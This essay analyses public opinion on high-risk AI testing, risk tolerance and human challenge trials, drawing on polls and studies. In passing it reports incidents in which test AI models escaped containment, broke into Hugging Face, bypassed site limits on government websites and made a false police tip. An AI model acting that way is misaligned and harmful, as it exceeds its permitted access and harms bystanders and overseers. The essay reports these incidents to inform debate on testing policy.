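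People seem to spread blame more widely when the AI has a user. TechRadar's *'You could be responsible for what your AI does'* reports a survey for Eskenzi PR, a public relations agency, about personal AI agents that break the law. In that survey, 40% of Britons held the company that built the agent responsible, 25% the service that the agent was accessing, and 18% the person using it. A public relations agency's survey deserves some caution, but the comparison suggests that people hold the developer more responsible when the developer itself was running the AI, as in most of the failed tests.

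### Whether opinion moved

The closest thing to a comparison of opinion before and after the failures is a monthly poll by Reuters and Ipsos. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of US adults in September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the series began in March. Only 11% thought the effect was positive.

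This is weak evidence of a change. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. The margin on the difference between two polls is larger than on either alone. If the August poll was about as precise, it is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points,

so a rise of 3 points could easily be chance. The August figure is also a poor baseline, because OpenAI and Anthropic had made their first disclosures in July. Any immediate reaction to Hugging Face would already be in the 36%.

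Another Reuters/Ipsos measure has data from before and after the failures. In October 2026, 62% of voters were concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as in August 2025. This is evidence against a large, lasting shift in opinion, although concern could have fallen and then recovered in between.

Opinion of AI was also worsening before these incidents, at least in Britain. The ONS, the UK's official statistics office, regularly asks adults whether AI will benefit them. The share who disagreed that it will rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face disclosure. A more negative result in the autumn might therefore only continue this trend.

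In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and one of the company's scientists, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. Major AI companies called for a slowdown in AI development that month. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of those calls. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that Priya Minhas of the pollster Opinium attributed the British public's growing caution to people inside the industry speaking out.

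A poll from late September therefore measures the reaction to all of this at once. Subtracting the effect of the warnings would not isolate the effect of the failures, because the failures may have helped prompt the warnings and may have made them more believable.

The September polls show where opinion stood better than they show what had moved it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development without stopping it. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that general support for outside checks remained high.

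Opinium gave Britons the option of stopping altogether, which YouGov's list lacked, but it asked about AI development rather than tests. Even at a time of alarming news, only 18% favoured stopping development of the most powerful systems altogether, while 37% favoured a pause until stronger safeguards were in place. Support for halting dangerous tests may differ. Some people who want development to continue might see no need to test without safeguards, and some who want a pause might expect developers to spend it testing.

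### Telling people about the incident

Only one study presented the Hugging Face story to people and observed their reactions. Engagious, a company that tests political messages, ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script so that researchers can see which passages persuade them. The company's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

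The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of AI companies had warned of them. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Risks that participants had treated as conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them. Many were horrified, and several groups compared the story to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

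Engagious names no sponsor, does not say how many people took part, and publishes no dial scores in its summary. Its stated purpose was to understand reactions to messages on AI risk, and it presents the result as a compelling case for "safety guardrails", so the client probably wanted such a case. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing a weak argument that AI makes people dumber and openly acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. It did not randomly assign participants to scripts. The story may well have made the difference, as Engagious believes, but this design cannot establish that.

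Most participants had not heard of Hugging Face before the session, even though the second round took place three to four weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The groups were small and not nationally representative, but if the same was true of Americans generally, the incident could not have changed national polls much in August, however much it shocked those who knew of it.

After describing a test in which an AI system escaped and attacked another company, the script called for the US Department of Energy to test AI systems for risks, along with mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch" and other measures. Liberal participants were receptive, and conservatives grudgingly so. Engagious records no one objecting that more testing might cause more incidents of the same kind. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked who was regulating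 the regulators. People seem able to hear about a failed test and still want more testing, provided somebody else does it. But the script didn't mention that a government test could fail in the same way, as AISI's had two weeks earlier.

### The official response

In the United States, the main argument has been about incident reporting. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Indian Express) that companies report such incidents voluntarily, so he could not be sure the OpenAI incident was unprecedented. He wants reporting of incidents and containment failures to be mandatory.

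Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Developers would also have to report certain grave events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if these happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger, yet on a plain reading their bill would not have required OpenAI to report it. This is probably because the draft dates from 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew of the incident.

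The Trump administration acted without waiting for Congress. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day of Anthropic's October report, officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. This at least partly answers the Philadelphia police's complaint about late notice. But a duty to notify does not address the 72 days in which Anthropic did not know it had anything to report, and it gives bystanders no say before a test begins.

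A court may also have to consider who is liable. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* mentions that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. AISI still allows access, but its staff must now justify it each time. Both changes make an accident less likely, but they also make the tests less realistic, and the tests may be somewhat worse at showing what a model would do in the hands of a real attacker.

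## How much risk people say they would accept

The polls on testing, and those taken after the failures of 2026, show what people want done about AI but not how much danger they would accept in return for a benefit. Researchers can ask about that directly by stating a probability of harm and a benefit. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) did this with 933 Australians in 2025, for AI in general but not for tests.

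### What Australians said

Noetel reports that 94% of respondents expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would still support a delay of 50 years. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

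The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) cites a November 2025 technical report for the survey, but neither that piece nor Noetel's article quotes the questions or answer options. The wording matters most for the aviation result. If respondents chose from a list of industries with aviation at the safe end, most of them may have meant only "very safe". Their answers would be better evidence of how much risk they accept if they were shown the death rates.

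"Safety standards" can also mean practices, such as how problems are reported, rather than a death rate. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* credits the safety of flying partly to a system in which anyone in the industry can report a problem anonymously and without punishment. Someone who wants AI companies to adopt a similar system is not necessarily setting a limit on deaths.

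People answering the question about delay chose between two levels of risk, so choosing delay does not show that the 80% would accept the remaining 0.5% risk. They also gave up something that most of them don't yet have. A ten-year delay would harm a patient who had to wait that much longer for a cure, and Noetel does not say whether the question mentioned such losses.

The question about climate change and longer lives comes closest to measuring acceptance, because it offers a benefit, states a risk and lets people refuse. The answers also make it seem that many respondents did not mean the aviation standard as a limit in all circumstances. If the half who did not refuse would take the 1% risk, at least 44% of the sample (94 + 50 − 100) wanted AI to be as safe as flying but would also accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a large enough benefit. Some of that half may have been unsure, which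 would lower the figure.

Many of them probably also did not believe in the danger they were asked about. In October 2025, the Australian polling firm Roy Morgan asked 1,413 people whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 75% said no. Some of those people may still see a risk of catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might well answer no to a yes-or-no question. But people who have never taken a risk seriously are unlikely to have a settled view of how much of it they would tolerate.

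### The claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier

Noetel's headline claim is that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the public expects it to be. The claim compares aviation's risk of death, 1 in 30 million per flight or about 150 deaths a year, with forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. A risk of death per flight isn't directly comparable to a chance of catastrophe by 2100, and dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, not 4,000.

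Noetel gives no formula, but his comparison with crashing airliners suggests that he converted both sides to deaths per year. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day, which matches his image of five full Dreamliners with roughly 330 people on each.

The rest can be worked out backwards. Over the 75 years to 2100, 600,000 deaths a year come to 45 million. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the catastrophe must kill 2.25 billion people on average, because

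0.02 × 2.25 billion = 45 million.

Noetel also gives a multiple of 30,000, based on AI experts' views. If that multiple uses the 12% estimate, the same steps give about 2.8 billion deaths. The two death tolls are close, which suggests that both multiples came from a calculation like this one.

Both sides of the comparison are probably expected deaths per year, which makes it fairer than it first appears. But it sets all deaths from flying against all deaths from AI, and many people never fly. A person who takes ten flights a year has a risk of 1 in 3 million from flying and, on the forecasters' lower figure, about 1 in 13,000 from AI, which makes AI about 225 times as dangerous for that person. The multiple also depends on which aviation figure is used. Gizmodo puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. If that is also a risk per flight, using it in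 place of 1 in 30 million would raise the multiple from 4,000 to about 13,000.

The same safety limit can look strict or lax depending on the time period used to state it. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online post that collects safety limits from many industries, includes an international standard for electronic safety systems. For equipment in continuous use, the standard's strictest level allows a 1 in 100 million chance of dangerous failure per hour, which adds up to about 0.7% over 75 years. Comparing a risk per hour or per flight directly with a risk per century can therefore be misleading. The standard doesn't indicate how much risk people would tolerate from AI, because one failed safety system is far less serious than a global catastrophe.

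The largest uncertainty is in the expert estimates, partly because experts define catastrophe in different ways. In AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys*, the median estimate from AI experts is 3.9% for a disaster by 2100 that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. AI Impacts also doubts the sample, because the organisers had invited a non-expert as an AI expert. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

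A more recent survey, by the University of Queensland and MIT, defines catastrophe much more loosely. It questioned a panel of 272 experts (UQ News, 2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations added no new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of democratic norms or privacy, so it might kill nobody. If such an event did kill a million people, a 10% chance over five years would mean 20,000 expected deaths a year, about 133 times the toll of aviation. That probability is five times the forecasters' 2% by 2100, but the resulting multiple of aviation's toll is only a thirtieth of theirs.

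These estimates do not support the claim that AI already meets the aviation standard. For a catastrophe that would kill 2.25 billion people, expected deaths would fall to 150 a year only if its chance by 2100 were about 1 in 200,000. The forecasters' estimates would have to be too high by a factor of thousands. They could be, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against, whereas investigators count deaths in air crashes. The safest conclusion is that people who study the risk put it far above that of flying, though how far depends heavily on definitions.

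The weaker part of the headline is its figure for the risk the public will tolerate. Noetel uses the aviation death rate, but he reports no result showing that respondents chose that number. SARA's question about climate change and longer lives gives a more direct comparison. Half of the respondents refused a 1% risk, and the forecasters' estimates are 2 to 12 times that. By this measure, the forecasters expect more risk than at least half of Australians say they would accept even for very large benefits, but the gap is far smaller than 4,000-fold.

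### When benefit counts for more than risk

Other research suggests that people care more about what AI can do for them than about its dangers. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 Germans to each rate 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do in the next decade, from improving our health to determining warfare. Participants used six-point scales to rate how likely each development was, how risky it was to them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall.

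The researchers then looked for a formula that would predict the average overall rating of a statement from its average risk and benefit. On a scale where 0 is neutral, and leaving out a term that made no significant difference, they found

V = 0.012 − 0.490R + 0.672B,

where V is the overall value, R the perceived risk and B the perceived benefit. An increase in benefit therefore raised the value of a statement by more than an equal increase in risk lowered it.

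It would be wrong to conclude that people overlook the risks. Across all 71 statements, the average risk rating was 0.347 and the average benefit rating was −0.052, so the formula gives

V = 0.012 − 0.170 − 0.035 = −0.193,

very near the actual average of −0.197. Risk lowers the result by 17 points and benefit by fewer than 4. Benefit has the larger weight, but most of the negative verdict comes from risk, because people thought most of the developments were risky and, on average, neither useful nor useless.

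The team's companion study, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), put the same 71 statements to 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. The public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, while the experts gave it a third as much. The experts also saw less risk and more benefit. If this pattern holds for high-risk tests, which the study did not cover, the people who design a test and the people it might harm could disagree about whether it is acceptable even if they agree on the facts.

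People may have done little weighing of risks against benefits when they gave these ratings. They rated riskier statements as less useful, a pattern that psychologists have found for many technologies. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI supervising private life may rate it as dangerous, useless and bad without considering each question separately. The formula accounts for 96.5% of the variation between statements, and such a close match would be expected if the three scales mostly recorded the same feeling.

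Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, object that general risk ratings don't show what people are worried about. A person who calls it risky for AI to decide legal cases might be thinking of wrongful convictions, discrimination, or a judge without empathy. The researchers therefore presented 488 Germans with a scenario about AI in legal disputes. In one task the AI gave legal advice, and in the other it proposed a settlement in place of a human judge. The researchers asked participants what risks and benefits they foresaw, whether the risk was acceptable, and how they had weighed the risks against the benefits.

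Kieslich and colleagues found that people could name a broad variety of risks and benefits and made complex trade-offs between them. Few people would have thought much about AI mediation before the survey, so this is encouraging for surveys about high-risk tests, which are also unfamiliar. Unlike a single risk rating, their approach would also show whether someone who rejects a test fears that the AI will escape, distrusts the company or doubts that the test would find anything.

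### How both results can hold

The Australian and German results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. The German survey asked people to judge each development on the assumption that it would "come true", and how likely they thought it was had almost no relation to how they valued it (a correlation of 0.05). SARA, the Australian survey, stated the probability of a catastrophic outcome. Someone can welcome AI that diagnoses illness and still refuse to accept a 1% chance of disaster in return for it.

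A formula based on everyday uses also can't be extended to catastrophes. The worst answer on a six-point scale is the same for a scam as for the end of civilisation, so the scale can't show that one is vastly worse. The formula also implies that a large enough benefit can make up for any risk. Half of the Australians turned down a stable climate and 20 more years of life, which suggests that no realistic benefit would have been enough for them, though the other half apparently did take the benefit into account.

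Public attitudes also depend on who gains and who loses. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that varied the described effects of AI in the workplace. Demand for strict regulation was highest when AI eliminated jobs without raising firms' profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Few people would gain from a catastrophe, which may be another reason people judge catastrophic risks by a stricter standard than the risks of a chatbot or a medical scanner.

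A high-risk test doesn't closely match either kind of study. Like SARA's questions, it involves a small chance of serious harm, but most of its benefit is a lower chance of harm later. SARA's question about delay also offered a lower risk of catastrophe, but getting it required waiting, without creating a new danger.

### Weighing the risk of a test against the risk it removes

The simplest way to judge such a trade is to compare expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a test has a chance q of causing a certain harm, such as a break-in at outside companies. Without the test, the same harm has a chance p1 of happening after release. With the test, the developer finds and fixes some of the problems, which lowers that chance to p2. If the harm has size H, then

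expected harm without the test = p1 × H

expected harm with the test = (q + p2) × H.

The test reduces expected harm if q + p2 is smaller than p1, or

q < p1 − p2.

This assumes that the developer will release the system either way and that an accident would do the same harm during the test as after release. If testers would stop an accident sooner than users would, H is smaller for the test, so a test with a larger q can still be worthwhile.

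The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works. The harm is a break-in that costs outsiders $50 million.

| Choice | Chance of harm during the test | Chance of harm after release | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | none | 4% | $2 million |
| Test with a live internet connection, then release | 1% | 1% | $1 million |
| Test without an outside connection, then release | 0.1% | 1.5% | $0.8 million |
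| Do not build the system | none | none | none |

The test with a live connection passes because its 1% risk is smaller than the 3 points it removes from the later risk, which falls by three quarters, from 4% to 1%. If the model hid its abilities and the test cut the later risk by only a fifth, to 3.2%, the test would add more risk than it removed.

People who understand this arithmetic could still reject the test with the live connection. One reason is that the total does not show who bears the risk. Suppose the harm after release would fall on the developer's customers, while the harm from the test would fall on a company unconnected to the product. The test lowers the customers' expected loss from $2 million to $500,000 and raises the other company's from nothing to $500,000. Society as a whole benefits, but the other company bears a risk that, unlike a volunteer in a medical trial, it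 never agreed to. The developer could offer to pay for any damage, which would help if money can repair the loss.

Outsiders may also be more cautious than the people who run the test. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), respondents who said they were more willing to take risks were also more in favour of developing AI. Each additional point on a 0-to-10 scale of willingness was associated with an increase of about 0.2 points in agreement. A test with a live connection exposes both cautious and risk-tolerant people, regardless of what they would have chosen.

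Someone might also doubt the numbers, because the developer usually supplies them and has an interest in running the test cheaply and releasing the product. In this example the test stops being worthwhile once q exceeds 3%, so the conclusion would be wrong if the developer had understated the danger by just over a factor of three. Only 23% of the Australians in SARA trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. An estimate from a body with no commercial interest in the product would be more convincing, but could still be wrong, as the UK AISI's outdated judgement about internet access showed.

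A better test may also be available. In the comparison, testing with a live connection has a lower expected harm than not testing, and testing without one has the lowest, at $0.8 million. The test without a connection is less realistic and so misses more problems, but it is also much safer. With other numbers, the realistic test could have the lower expected harm. A person who refuses the riskier test may therefore support testing but want the developer to have tried the safer one first.

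The most far-reaching objection is that nobody has to build the system. The formula takes the 4% risk after release as given, so much of the test's benefit comes from reducing a danger that the developer is about to create. The 80% of Australians who would wait ten years for a safer technology might well choose the last row of the table. But not building the system also means losing whatever good it would have done. And if a competitor released a similar system untested, outsiders would face much the same 4% risk anyway, and the argument for running the test would be almost as strong as before.

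## What people think of deliberately infecting volunteers

Surveys about human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect consenting volunteers, are the best available evidence on how the public judges creating a danger to learn from it. Unlike the polls on AI testing, they usually describe the danger and then ask whether the research should go ahead.

The main attraction of a challenge trial is speed. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease in daily life. In a challenge trial, researchers expose every participant to the disease, so they may need only a few dozen people and a few weeks. Scientists have used the method to study malaria, influenza, dengue and cholera. *Payment in challenge studies* (Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues, 2020) reports about 22,000 participants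 over the past 70 years and only four serious adverse events in modern trials.

Critics object to making healthy people ill, especially with a disease that doctors can't reliably cure. This objection became pressing in 2020, when scientists proposed infecting volunteers with the COVID-19 virus to speed up the search for a vaccine. British regulators approved the first such study in February 2021. Most of the surveys are about COVID-19 trials.

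### A survey that explained the risks first

The most thorough survey, *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials* (Elsey, Manheim and colleagues, 2024), asked 1,999 US adults about challenge trials in general. The respondents were recruited in November 2022 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first read that researchers in these trials choose volunteers whom they do not expect to react badly and deliberately infect them.

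Respondents also read a list of benefits and a list of risks. The benefits included needing fewer participants and possibly getting a vaccine or treatment sooner. The risks included possible harm from the infection, a failed trial, and results that might not apply to the most vulnerable patients. Some respondents saw the benefits first and others the risks, so the order could not favour one side overall.

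On the next page, respondents answered three comprehension questions about what they had just read. Each had three possible answers, so someone guessing at random would get all three right about once in 27 attempts. Elsey and colleagues excluded the 474 people who got at least one wrong, nearly a quarter of the total. They also excluded 25 people who identified as non-binary, leaving 1,500, because the census data they needed for the next step record only male and female. In a separate analysis, this second exclusion made no difference to the results.

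Prolific's users are not representative of the country. In the raw data, 53.1% of respondents approved of President Biden, compared with 41.2% in the average of national polls that day. To correct for such differences, the researchers used multilevel regression and poststratification.

The regression estimates how answers vary with characteristics such as age, sex, education, income, race, party and state. It is multilevel because it treats each group's result as a departure from the average of all the groups. If few respondents live in Wyoming, for instance, the estimate for Wyoming depends less on their answers and more on the general pattern.

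In the poststratification step, the model predicts the answers of every combination of characteristics, and the researchers average the predictions according to how many such people live in the United States. Suppose that 90% of graduates and 75% of other people support a trial. In a sample that is 60% graduates, support would be 84%. If graduates make up only 35% of the population, the corrected figure is

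0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 75% ≈ 80%.

After this correction, the estimate of Biden's approval fell to 40.4%, very close to the national average. This was a fairly easy test because the model included party, and approval of a president follows party closely. Like the weighting of other online panels, the method cannot correct for things the model left out, and people who sign up for Prolific are all willing to take part in some kind of research.

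The study also had an author on the research team of 1Day Sooner, a group founded to campaign for COVID-19 challenge trials. The researchers registered their plan for analysing the public's answers in advance and published the data, so they had little room to choose a flattering analysis. They still chose what to tell respondents, but the risks they listed included harm to volunteers and the chance of failure, which seems reasonably fair.

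### What Americans accepted

Among respondents, 81% supported using challenge trials to develop treatments, 79% to develop vaccines and 77% to learn about diseases. Between 12% and 14% opposed each use, and the rest neither supported nor opposed it. When Elsey and colleagues asked whether researchers should be allowed to conduct such trials with appropriate precautions, 86% said yes and 10% said no. Another 3% said no because they were against all medical research on humans.

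This survey is rare in measuring both support and acceptance. Acceptance was higher, at 86%, which roughly equals the combined share of supporters and neutral respondents (86% to 88%, depending on the purpose). Most people who "neither support nor oppose" a challenge trial would therefore probably let it proceed. The comparison is imperfect because the question about permission mentioned precautions and offered no middle answer.

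The researchers then asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how important 15 factors were in deciding whether a trial was ethically acceptable. The public rated the risk to participants and the participants' understanding of that risk highest, above the benefit to the wider population and the time a trial might save. Participants' motives, such as whether they volunteered for the money, came last.

These ratings show what people want to know about a trial, but not how much risk they would tolerate. Someone who gives risk a 10 might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death or refuse a one-in-a-million chance.

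About 70% thought a trial run by an independent research group was more acceptable than one run by a for-profit drug company, and about 25% had no preference, leaving about 5% who preferred the company. Similarly, in Gallup's poll on AI, far more people chose independent experts than companies to carry out safety tests. People can prefer an independent group and still accept a company's trial. The involvement of a for-profit company ranked in roughly the bottom third of factors in whether a trial is acceptable at all, with an average of 6.8 out of 10.

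### Existing treatments and rescue treatments

When asked to compare a trial for a disease that already has some treatments or vaccines with a trial for a disease that has none, respondents were roughly neutral on average, with opinions spread widely in both directions. Oddly, though, a clear majority preferred a trial that has rescue treatments, in case a participant unexpectedly becomes seriously ill, to a trial that has none.

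Elsey and colleagues measured the difference with a statistic called the probability of superiority. It compares two ratings by the same person, A and B. In its usual form it is

PS = (share who rate A higher) + ½ × (share who rate them the same).

Each person answered one question that mentioned rescue and one that did not. People tended to prefer the trial with treatments more strongly when the question mentioned rescue. The difference was large, at .75 on a scale where .5 means no overall difference and 1 means that everyone's preference was stronger when rescue was mentioned.

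The figure of .75 means that, if ties are split evenly, three people had a stronger preference under the rescue wording for every one who had a weaker preference. It does not mean that 75% of people wanted rescue treatments. The researchers describe the result as about three quarters of people reacting to the wording, but the true share could be lower, because a split of 60% stronger, 30% the same and 10% weaker also gives .75.

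According to the researchers, the general wording makes people think about the benefit, since a trial that might find a treatment is worth more when the disease has none. The rescue wording instead makes them think about a sick volunteer whom nobody can help. But a disease with no treatments has no rescue treatments either, so anyone who objects to the second trial has a reason to worry about the first.

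This may not be purely a framing effect, in which only the wording changes. An existing vaccine may be useless to someone who is already infected, so the two questions describe somewhat different situations, and Elsey and colleagues concede that the comparison is not completely clean. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers surveyed a small group of people who run clinical trials, the difference was nearly the same (.73).

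The result suggests that answers to a survey about high-risk AI tests could depend on which facts the survey mentions. Respondents who read that nobody has yet measured a model's hacking ability might think mainly of what people could learn from a test, while those who read that nobody could stop the model if it escaped might think mainly of the danger, even though both statements could be true of the same test.

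### When the benefits were certain

The largest survey, *Broad cross-national public support for accelerated COVID-19 vaccine trial designs* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2020), questioned 5,920 people in eight mostly English-speaking countries and territories in May 2020, early in the pandemic. Of these, 2,988 were randomly assigned to compare a challenge trial with a standard vaccine trial, and 75% preferred the challenge trial. The others compared a standard trial with one that saved time by merging two stages of testing, and 63% preferred the merged design.

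Respondents had to study a table describing the two trials for at least a minute before continuing. In one version, the challenge trial would infect 80 young volunteers, and the standard trial would enrol 9,000 people. If the vaccine worked, the challenge trial would make it available six months sooner and save 1.2 million lives. Elsey and colleagues criticise this description because real trials cannot guarantee such gains, so it may have made the challenge trial look better than it would in practice.

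The 75% is also hard to read as acceptance of a trade-off because the question did not ask people to accept more deaths among volunteers in return for fewer elsewhere. In the same version of the table, one participant would probably die in the standard trial, from catching the virus in daily life, while it was "very unlikely" that anyone would die in the challenge trial. The challenge trial was better for society and, going by the expected deaths, safer for the participants as a group. The main reason left to reject it was an objection to infecting people deliberately, and the 75% does show that most people did not find this objection decisive.

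Broockman and colleagues varied the figures at random, so the challenge trial had a smaller advantage in some versions. Support for it was still 71% when the standard trial had the lowest rates of infection and death. The time saved also made little difference. Support was 72% or 73% when the challenge trial saved two months and 74% to 78% when it saved six, even though the number of lives saved rose from 400,000 to 1.2 million.

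Tripling the benefit raised support by only a few points. Perhaps people thought saving 400,000 lives was already more than enough to justify the trial, or perhaps they chose between "faster" and "slower" without paying much attention to the numbers.

Grimwade and colleagues gave 264 members of the British public descriptions of challenge trials with different levels of risk. The chance of a serious side effect, or of death from one, ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. As the risk rose, respondents became less willing to let someone take part, and at each level they were less willing when the risk was of death than when it was of a serious side effect.

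The difference in design probably explains much of this. People in the British study judged all the levels of risk and could compare them, while each person in the larger survey saw only one set of figures. The Australian survey that asked about a 1% risk of catastrophe may have had the same weakness if respondents saw no other probability. Some of the half who refused 1% might have refused 0.1% just as readily.

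### Approving of a trial and joining one

Researchers in Britain and Singapore asked people more directly whether a COVID-19 challenge study should take place in their own country. *Public attitudes to a human challenge study with SARS-CoV-2* (Barker, Collet and colleagues, 2022) reports an October 2020 survey of 2,441 UK adults, most of them from a YouGov panel, and focus groups with 57 people, some of whom had taken the survey. *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies* (Young, Giubilini and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 612 people in Singapore, who were asked similar questions. Respondents to both surveys watched a short animation about challenge studies.

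A smaller study, *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies* (Emary, te Water Naude and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 349 volunteers whom doctors in Oxford had screened for an early trial of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine, and interviewed 102 of them. The article is about preparing for "Disease X", a name for whatever causes the next pandemic, but the survey and interviews took place in September and October 2020 and were about COVID-19.

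| Survey | Date and sample | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and colleagues | November 2022; 1,500 US adults after exclusions | Whether researchers should be allowed to run challenge trials, with precautions | 86% yes |
| Broockman and colleagues | May 2020; 2,988 people in eight countries and territories | Choose a challenge trial or a standard trial of a COVID-19 vaccine | 75% challenge trial |
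| Barker and colleagues | October 2020; 2,441 UK adults | Whether a COVID-19 challenge study should take place in the UK | 69% agree |
| Young and colleagues | February–August 2023; 612 people in Singapore | Whether a COVID-19 challenge study should take place in Singapore | 61% agree, 14% disagree |
| Emary and colleagues | September–October 2020; 349 people screened for a vaccine trial | Whether they would have joined that trial if it had involved infection and isolation | 38% agree |

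The first four results are more similar than they appear, because the Singapore survey had a neutral option. A quarter of respondents chose it, and 81% of those who took a side were in favour. Opinion may also differ between countries. When Broockman and colleagues gave people in Britain and Singapore the same choice, 81% in Britain and 66% in Singapore preferred the challenge trial.

The Singapore answers suggest that many people accept a challenge study without being convinced that it is worth the risk. Only 49% agreed that the benefits outweigh the potential risks, 12 points below the share who thought the study should take place. About 80% would let people join either of two trials that the researchers described, both with a low risk of serious harm. The most likely reason is that 88% thought it was up to the individual to decide whether the risk was acceptable. For these respondents,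 the volunteer's consent seems to largely replace the need for a favourable balance of risks and benefits, but it could not justify exposing bystanders to the risks of an AI test.

Approval was also much more common than willingness to volunteer. In Britain, 69% wanted the study to go ahead but only 33% would let researchers infect them. In Singapore, 38% would consider volunteering, and 56% would not want a family member to take part. Approving of a study and declining to join it are consistent, but the gap shows that some of the approval came from people who expected someone else to bear the risk.

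Even among the people screened for the Oxford trial, who had already offered to take an experimental vaccine, only 38% would have joined if it had meant infection and isolation. Fewer still, 26%, agreed that they would accept infection "only with significant financial compensation". Emary and colleagues acknowledge that this statement combines two questions. Someone willing to be infected for nothing could reasonably disagree with it, so the lower figure does not show that money put people off.

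In their interviews, several people objected that doctors had no reliable cure, which fits the American result on rescue treatments. Others worried about long COVID, or about leaving their children without a healthy parent. Some thought the trial more acceptable because they expected to catch the virus anyway. One person would have supported a trial to test a vaccine but was doubtful about a trial that only studied how the virus spreads. That distinction made little difference to the American public's support.

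In the British and Singaporean surveys, about 80% of respondents in each country also said they trusted scientists to take precautions so that the study would not harm the local community. A challenge study can in principle infect outsiders, which is why volunteers stay in a quarantine unit. But these answers don't show whether respondents would accept a risk to the community, because someone who trusts the precautions completely thinks there is almost no risk.

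### Paying people for risk

Many research guidelines warn against paying volunteers for the risk they take. The usual fear is that a large payment will distort a person's judgement and lead them to take part against their own interests, which is called undue inducement. The public is far more willing to pay for risk. In the survey by Grimwade and colleagues, 91.7% of the public agreed that payment should take account of risk, with extra compensation for actual harm, compared with 27.8% of a small group of experts on challenge trials. On average, public respondents wanted to pay about three times the minimum wage. In Singapore, 92% thought volunteers should be paid for the risks they take.

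Many people do see a danger in large payments. In the same British survey, 71.6% agreed that large sums could impair volunteers' judgement. Barker and colleagues found that 74% thought people in financial difficulty might volunteer without fully considering the risks. Evidently, many people who see this danger still think it would be worse to underpay someone who takes a risk for the benefit of others.

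Grimwade and colleagues argue that an offer of money cannot coerce anyone, because a person who refuses it is no worse off than before. They also reject the concern that a large fee is an undue inducement. In their view, an ethics board should already have rejected any trial with an unreasonable risk, and if it is reasonable to join a trial for nothing, it is also reasonable to join it for a large fee. They add that society lets people earn more for dangerous jobs, and that exploiting volunteers by paying them too little for what they endure is the greater wrong.

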